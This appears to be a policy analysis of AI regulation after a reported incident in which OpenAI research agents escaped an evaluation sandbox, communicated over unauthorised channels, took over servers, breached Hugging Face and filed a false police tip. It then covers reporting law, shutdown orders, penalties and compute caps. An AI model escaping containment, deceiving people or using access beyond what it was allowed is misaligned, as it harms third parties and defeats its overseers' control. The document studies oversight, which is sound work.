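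OpenAI could have disputed the earlier dates, because the bill does not define loss of control and in early July the company believed it had contained the problem by taking the server offline. That argument would have been much weaker by 20 July, since the agents had broken into another company. An earlier report would not have stopped the attack by itself. Officials would have had to understand the report and persuade or order OpenAI to keep the evaluations switched off within a few days.

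The exclusion for test results in Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would probably not have exempted OpenAI from reporting. ExploitGym was designed to produce hacking inside a sandbox, but the agents went outside the sandbox. The exclusion also requires the test to be the sole cause of the behaviour, and OpenAI found that the agents had learned to communicate through unauthorised channels during earlier training.

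### The EU rules and the research exemption

An attack that took over servers at another company and copied private data should count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. OpenAI announced its involvement in a blog post a day after making the connection, but that does not count as a report to the AI Office. According to KQED, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities", which may or may not include the AI Office.

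Whether the AI Act applies at all is disputed. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during testing. OpenAI's position looks strongest for the research model that drove the attack, since the company never intended to release it.

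The argument for applying the Act starts from Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from a model's development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If every test before release were exempt, a provider could ignore some of the risks Article 55 requires it to assess. The companies could answer that Article 55 covers the development of models that later reach the market, not research models that never do.

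The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that model also took part in the attack and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's first notice distinguished Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already available to customers. If it was on the EU market by then, the exemption for pre-market testing would not apply. OpenAI might still claim that the version under test, which had reduced safeguards, was a separate research model.

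The exemption for testing also has an exception for tests in "real world conditions". The Act uses this term for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox, so the exception is a weak basis for a case even though the agents got onto the internet.

Timing could be another obstacle. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack, so a company could object to a fine for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate risk assessment, or a failure to report, had continued after 2 August.

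### The Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

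On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. Mission Local mentions one possible case, citing a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. In Stanciuc's article of 6 December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales and would give the companies a reason to contest the research exemption in court.

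### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing, although it had not supported the bill before Governor Newsom signed it.

The proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the agents' control of OpenAI's own package server in late June, because no third party was involved at that stage. It would also not cover the false police tip, because the model did not need to get past any security to fill in a public form.

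A definition based on harm to third parties would therefore give the state little warning of an attack like this one. Legislators could fix much of this by expanding the definition to include any case in which a model gains administrator rights it should not have or reaches a network its developer had closed to it. Such events leave traces in logs, so an auditor could check whether a company had reported them.

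Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI also has a reputation to repair with regulators and investors. OpenAI's motives don't make the proposed monitoring less useful. The company found that its existing monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had they been running on these evaluations.

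### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit he filed on 16 November relies on two older, broader laws instead of SB 53.

California is suing OpenAI under two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about its safety measures. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order that changes how the company works. Boone adds that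 Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report is good evidence for this. It shows that staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June after linking it to suspicious network activity, and that evaluations resumed two days after OpenAI found the server compromised. In OpenAI's defence, the agents used previously unknown flaws, and the company had blocked the ones it had found. But it had already seen agents discover one new flaw in the server, so it had reason to expect others.

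OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's breaches support his point that the problem is common. They do not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a careful company should prepare for a risk that every lab has identified. The deception claim will instead depend on what OpenAI told the public about its testing and whether that was true at the time.

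The case shows that a state can act without an AI-specific law, and neither of these older laws limits it to incidents that injure people. But a lawsuit comes after the damage and may take years. It also gives other providers little guidance on which events they must report and when, unless a judgment or settlement specifies them.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his 2024 bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill's final text defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if that harm never occurred. The events it listed included a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both descriptions fit what happened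 at OpenAI. The developer would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred.

OpenAI could still have disputed the link to critical harm, which SB 1047 defined in terms of mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or harm of comparable severity. The argument would have resembled the one over "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53, except that it would have applied to the whole escape rather than only to the deception.

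It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its evaluations. On 27 June its staff decided not to stop them, and in the days before 19 July they did not know that the agents had got out. The ability to shut a model down helps with these problems only if the company also has good monitoring and clear rules on when to shut it down. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

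SB 1047's yearly outside audits might have done more. Calvin argues that they would have let the state start work earlier on measures against loss of control. An auditor who asked which evaluations OpenAI monitored could have discovered that ExploitGym was not among them. But the audits would have started only in 2026, so the first one might not have finished before July.

Newsom vetoed the bill because, in his view, limiting it to the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That objection has some force for cheap models with dangerous abilities, but not for this attack, which came from advanced models at one of the largest companies. His office now replies that SB 53 was built to be updated. Two members of Congress who opposed the earlier bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna prefers a federal institute that would regulate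 reinforcement learning. Such an institute could have examined the training in which OpenAI's agents first learned to exchange messages, two months before they reached Hugging Face.

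## Restricting or withdrawing a model

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing. But if a provider does not accept that its model is dangerous, or is unwilling to lose the income, only a public authority can make it act. The authority can restrict the model, for instance by closing it to certain users. It can withdraw the model, which stops further supply, or recall it, which means trying to take it back from those who already have it. The EU has all three powers. California's SB 53 contains none of them, and Congress has several competing versions of them to choose from.

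### From suspicion to recall in the EU

Suppose the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns the AI Office that a hosted model gives unskilled users working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The AI Office would probably start with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the provider's technical documentation, test results and other information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received the first such requests in late August 2026.

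If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The provider must give the evaluators access, which can include the source code. The office can also go straight to an evaluation when it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the panel. The EU has some capacity for such tests. Cornelißen notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

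If the evaluation confirms the warning, the Commission can ask the provider under Article 93 to reduce the risk, perhaps by blocking detailed questions about pathogens. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Act does not require the Commission to try the milder measures first. However, EU law requires its actions to be proportionate, so a recall would be hard to defend if a filter would have solved the problem.

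Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider may offer its own commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case. The provider also has a right to be heard, based on EU product-safety law. It gets the reasons for a planned measure and at least ten working days to respond, unless the danger is too urgent, in which case it is heard afterward. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

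The Act sets no timetable for the authority, so the sequence could take weeks or many months. The Commission has not yet used Article 93 against a frontier model. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

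### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce quickly suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use through a provisional order. The Secretary would need only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first have to warn the provider and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would take effect when the provider received it.

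The provider then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence is adequate. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. A provider that asks for a hearing on day 10 might wait until day 40 for a decision, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order. If the provider asked on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 15, the provisional order would lapse on day 22.

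A final order needs a written finding with the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing the risk, it must apply them and attach the result. The final order lasts 90 days, so the two orders together can stop a model for 135 days. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the current facts. The provider can ask for the order to end early and must get an answer within 14 days.

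The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the risk must exist today, but the disaster could be years away. A drafter who wants to reserve the power for emergencies should require that the disaster itself be expected soon.

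A provider could not avoid an order by renaming the model or retraining it slightly. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

### The kill switch bill, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

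The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would qualify, as would a loss of control or a model's interference with an instruction to shut down. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the department would have to wait for an incident and could not act on, for example, a test showing that a model can design a pathogen.

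The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Its main example is red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that agents were no longer in a test once they had escaped onto the internet.

The Senate negotiators' proposal would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. According to Stan, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft.

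Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let a judge decide whether to suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to be as large as in California's definition of catastrophic risk and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

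*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

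Calvin's objection is the stronger of the two, because a court that must weigh only one side's losses will tend to refuse an order. A court need not be slow, since judges in other fields can issue temporary orders within hours, and an independent decision protects against a careless or hostile official. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see passed.

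| Instrument | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed | Appeal | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk after an evaluation | No timetable; at least ten working days to respond unless urgent | EU courts | Doubtful; withdrawal and recall concern models on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate if necessary | Hearing in the department; federal court after a final order | Yes |
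| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | As soon as practicable after the order | Department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Unclear |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Not published | Not published | Federal court | Reported terms mention only release |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three sources | Depends on the court | The government must win in court first | Covers "release or use" |

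The kill switch bill doesn't make clear whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. A company becomes subject to the bill by selling a model, but the order can apply to any "covered technology" the company has, which could include a model it never sold. Adding one sentence to the bill would clarify this.

### What a provider can actually switch off

An order to restrict or withdraw a model is effective only to the extent that the provider controls the copies. The provider has nearly complete control over a hosted model, and it or its cloud partner can shut the model off within minutes. However, actions already started by agents running on the model may continue. An agent might have scheduled a payment or started a program on someone else's server, and both can proceed without the model. The provider therefore also needs to cancel the agents' passwords and find the jobs they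 left running.

Some banks, hospitals and governments run a provider's model on their own machines to keep their data private. The provider can require the software to renew its licence over the internet, for instance every 24 hours, and refuse renewal if ordered to restrict or withdraw the model. If the customer's network has no internet connection, the provider instead has to ask the customer to delete the files and confirm the deletion. It can do this only if it knows who has the model and its contracts require them to cooperate.

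A provider cannot effectively recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The provider can remove its own download page and ask other sites to take down their copies, but copies on private computers will keep working. In 2023, for example, Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model. Somebody posted the weights online within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the weights from spreading.

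The law has the same limit. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. The order covers modified versions of the model, but it does not bind someone unconnected with the developer who has already downloaded the weights. For open-weight models, the useful time for an order is therefore before publication. A provider could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, so that the provider and the authorities could find serious problems while a shutdown was still possible.

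Stopping internal use can be hard even though the company owns the machines. A large provider may have thousands of agents working on research, programming and security, and some of its monitoring may rely on the same model. The provider needs an inventory of every running copy and a way to keep the monitoring going.

Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether the company has stopped. The kill switch bill therefore requires the department to check compliance through audits, system data or on-site inspection. It also requires the company to preserve the weights, which investigators need but thieves could still steal. Section 8 has no inspection clause of its own, although the FRONTIER Act lets officials order an extra assessment of the largest providers.

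### Partial measures and fallback models

A complete shutdown is often unnecessary. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out alternatives, drawing on how security teams respond to computer intrusions. A provider can exclude certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a function or forbid a type of use, with shutdown as the last resort. The kill switch bill adopts the paper's idea and name, calling for officials to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" that starts with slowing the model down.

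For the model with the pathogen instructions, a provider could first block questions about growing and modifying dangerous microbes for everyone except laboratories it has checked, which would not affect people using the model for programming or translation. If users kept getting round the block, the provider could suspend answers to all biology questions, and shut the model down only if that failed. Section 8 would allow an order requiring these steps, because the Secretary can limit a restriction to particular people or purposes, or make it apply only while specified safeguards are missing.

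These measures work only if the provider has built them in advance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. If a provider can already sort its users by verified identity, location and purpose, the authorities can order restrictions short of a shutdown.

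Customers also need a replacement. The kill switch bill suggests moving them to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is easy to restore but may have the same flaw, so the provider should test it for the problem that prompted the order. The provider also needs enough spare computing capacity to serve all the customers who switch at once.

The bill requires officials to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but does not expressly require this when they issue an order. An order that disabled software in a power-grid control room could do more damage than the fault it was meant to stop. Requiring the department to first ask the provider which essential services use the model would reduce that danger. Asking would take little time if the provider kept a current list.

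Cornelißen advises customers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk from outages and price rises. Developers are advised to build their software so that they can change models by changing a setting rather than rebuilding the product, and to try a second provider or a self-hosted model at least once. For a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records, this trial would mean running the replacement on a sample of old records and having doctors compare the results.

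O'Brien and his colleagues recommended that providers agree with customers in advance that such corrections are permitted. A contract might state how much notice the customer gets, which fallback it can use and who pays for the disruption. An open-weight model makes a good fallback because no provider can switch it off, which also makes it hard to recall.

### When the penalties would deter

The maximum penalties differ widely, and some of them grow with each day of defiance.

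| Violation | Maximum penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defying a FRONTIER Act order | $10 million per violation per day | 45 days: $450 million |
| Defying a kill switch order | $20 million per day | 45 days: $900 million |
| Breaking the FRONTIER Act's reporting and documentation duties | $1 million per violation per day | 45 days: $45 million |
| Breaking the EU's duties or refusing a requested measure | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €20 billion turnover: €600 million |
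| Breaking SB 53 | $1 million per violation | One violation: $1 million |

A fine deters a company if it exceeds what the company expects to gain by disobeying. Suppose a provider with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns half of it, about $27 million a day, from one hosted model that costs $15 million a day to run. The provider makes $12 million a day from the model, so it would still make $2 million a day if it ignored an order and paid the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day. Under the kill switch bill's fine of $20 million a day, it would lose $8 million a day. A start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue would be too small for the kill switch bill to cover, but the FRONTIER Act's fine would use up its yearly revenue in ten days.

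In addition to the fine, the FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which is usually required. Anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs others to do so faces up to ten years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The criminal penalty is probably the better deterrent for the richest providers, because a chief executive can treat a company fine as a business expense but not a prison sentence.

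In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of a company's annual turnover, or at €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. That is a serious sum for a company deciding whether to carry out a risk assessment that might cost €20 million. It is less effective against a company determined to keep a profitable model on the market, because the maximum doesn't rise the longer the company refuses to comply. Over a year of refusal, the fine would come to €1.6 million a day, unless the Commission opened a second case.

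The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Without these fines, a company might find it cheaper to hide evidence than to obey the order that the evidence would lead to.

The SB 53 penalty is much smaller, at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 26 minutes, and one just over the law's $500 million threshold earns it in less than a day. The fine could still matter if a company feared the publicity of a lawsuit or if a court counted many separate violations. But it would not make a large company give up a profitable release, and SB 53 does not give the state a way to order one to do so.

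As with unreported incidents, how strongly a fine deters a company depends on the chance of detection. Anyone can see if a suspended hosted model is still responding to users, so a company that kept it running would expect to pay the fine. If the company secretly kept using the model internally and thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, a $450 million fine would deter it about as much as a certain fine of $45 million.

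The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's June 2026 framework proposed fines tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations. Tying fines to revenue would keep them from becoming negligible for the largest providers. For shutdown orders, a legislature could go further and set the daily fine at no less than the model's daily revenue, so that no provider of any size could profit from defying the order.

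### Mistaken orders

An authority that acts before a disaster will sometimes be wrong. A test may overstate what a model can do, or an attack attributed to one model may turn out to have come from another. A mistaken 45-day order would cost the provider in the example above $540 million in profit, and its customers would have losses too. Neither House bill provides for compensation.

The FRONTIER Act's main safeguards are the provider's chance to fix the problem, the expiry dates, and the rule that the Secretary must justify the order at the hearing. But the Secretary who issued the order also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. A court cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. It can overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a much easier test for the government to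 meet than Anthropic's "without deference" standard.

Under the kill switch bill, a company can go to a judge sooner, but the review inside the department is weaker. If the department does not answer the company's petition within five days, the petition fails automatically, so the company may never learn why.

A reasonable compromise would let an official suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, seven days. The judge would need access to technical experts whom neither side employs, and should weigh the harm of keeping the model available against the harm of suspending it. A dangerous model would go offline as fast as under Section 8, but a baseless order would last one week instead of six.

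### Political misuse

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because in a dispute over military use of Claude, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a district court set aside both the label and the instruction. In a parallel case in September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's conclusion as reasonable. The two rulings show that the outcome can depend heavily on which court hears a case and how far it defers to the government.

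Critics made a similar complaint about the June export controls, which the government imposed under an export statute because it had none written for restricting models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) cites objections to the escalation of government intervention from Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who usually oppose heavy regulation. They argue that even readers who disagree with Anthropic's politics should object.

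Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A provider could sue over any action that bypassed that section. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish final orders.

This protection depends on the reason the government gives. An official who described a restriction as a matter of trade or military supply rather than catastrophic risk could argue that Section 8 did not apply. Section 8 could also conflict with the kill switch bill. If Congress passed both, Homeland Security could not order a shutdown over catastrophic risk unless the kill switch law expressly referred to Section 8.

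Provisional orders also leave room for abuse. The Secretary does not have to publish them, and if one lapses without a final order, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. An official could take a company's new model off the market for 45 days, long enough to spoil its launch, and then let the order lapse. The bill only prevents the official from doing this again on the same facts. Publishing every provisional order, with security details removed, and allowing courts to review it after it lapses would make such abuse much riskier for the official.

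### Reluctance to act

Officials may also fail to use the power when they should. If the Secretary suspends a popular model, millions of users will notice the same day, but no one will see a disaster that the order prevented. The government may itself depend on the model, or fear that a suspension would help foreign competitors.

None of these texts obliges the authority to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to reply. Only the largest providers have such assessors, so for the others the department would depend on incident reports and its own staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would implement it. The bill provides for an under secretary,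 whom the Secretary appoints, and for fees to cover the cost of registering companies, but it authorises no other money.

The reports to Congress would not reveal inaction either, because they cover the orders the Secretary issued but not the referrals he or she turned down. Congress could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days, with reasons, and could have the refusals included in the twice-yearly report. It could also ask the department to publish in advance which test results or incidents would normally lead to an order. An official could still decide against an order, but would have to explain why the case was different.

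## Limiting training compute and checking that the limit is kept

A withdrawal order cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but a cap on training compute could prevent anyone from training it. No country has such a cap, though the idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

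### How a cap would operate

Governments first choose the limit, then require owners of large groups of AI chips, called clusters, to register each cluster. The register shows the most computation each cluster could have done in a given time. Proposals often measure a cluster's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a month, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

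The provider then declares each training run in advance. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the owner of those 10,000 chips declares a run of 5 × 10²³. The run is legal, but it uses only 2% of the cluster's capacity for the month. The owner may be using the other 98% to answer customers' requests, or to train a model with about 25 times the compute the cap allows. Inspectors therefore need to check what the chips are doing as well as count them. If the records are inconsistent, the authority can stop the run, demand an explanation and have the chips switched off.

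### Two proposed caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a high cap in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower one. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their full draft treaty, with comments on each article.

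| | Aguirre | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of models that already exist |
| Oversight below the cap | Reports from 10²⁵ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP |
| Limit on models in use | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None for existing models |
| Clusters under control | About 1,000 H100s or more | More than 16 H100s |
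| AI research | No general restriction | Bans or controls on work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train |

Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because it was more than any system had used at the time, and accepts that another number may prove better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so some runs may have reached 10²⁷ by now.

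His limit on speed covers computation during use, which a cap on training would miss. It would allow a single AI system to use at most about 100,000 H100s at once. His counting method, set out in the essay's *Appendixes*, also covers distillation, because a small model's count includes the training compute of the larger model it was distilled from. The 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would count as about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10²⁴.

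Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop new training runs above the cap, including foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. Within about a year, companies would register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Large clusters would need regular permission to continue from a remote "governor", which would track how much they had computed and could withhold that permission. An international agency would later receive the same reports and could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if that became safe.

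This would burden few companies, but Aguirre does not expect it to stop every dangerous model. He relies on strict liability and licensing for roughly human-level AI, and uses the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. He also concedes that the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation".

The MIRI researchers set their cap slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. They say that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they prefer to err on the low side because a cap that is too high could be disastrous. They set a separate limit of 10²³ because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Many of these models are open-weight, so governments cannot stop people from using them but might stop large modifications. The other two numbers, 16 H100s and 10²² FLOP, are consistent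 with each other, since 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Under the draft, a laboratory planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code, its data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only training methods from an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. It can also exempt safer projects, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, from the cap.

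A country suspected of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the coalition finds a violation, it can demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions, and the draft permits sabotage or military action as a last resort. A serious weakness of the procedure is that a surprise inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to find what inspectors are not allowed to see.

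### Finding the chips

Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues compare how quickly a cluster of a given size could reach their training-compute cap with how soon they expect governments to register all clusters of that size.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
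| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 H100 | 32 years | Never |

The timetable for the smallest clusters conflicts with the draft's own text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100s. A country could miss that deadline without hiding any clusters, but its rivals would have trouble telling whether it was hiding some.

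Satellites can find sites with 10,000 chips or more by their size, heat and power lines. The chips in a 100,000-H100 data centre draw about 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, governments would need sales records, mandatory declarations and informants.

Sales records are a good starting point because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced ones. But the records don't show where smuggled chips end up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The draft would also require monitoring of new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is easier than finding those already sold.

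### Checking what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to use and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. The table combines these ratings with the non-technical methods in the MIRI draft.

| Means | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Manufacturers have sales records; a full register is only a proposal | Smuggled and resold chips |
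| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Exist now | Miss companies' own data centres and work split between cloud companies |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work between cloud companies or countries |
| Power monitoring | Works now for large sites | Cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Financial records | Exist now | Work best against private companies in market economies |
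| On-site inspection | Common in arms control; not yet used for a compute cap | Host country's consent; military secrets |
| Whistleblower rewards | Exist for financial fraud; a bill on chip exports has passed the US Senate | Weak against secret state projects |
| Meters inside the chip | Research | No working prototypes |

Cloud records already show which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, which is enough detail to help check that a compute limit is kept. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

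A meter inside the chip would count operations directly. One design spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which shuts off its part of the chip when its allowance runs out. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor all data entering and leaving it. The cheapest option uses the performance counters that H100s already have, but these were designed for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to tamper with them.

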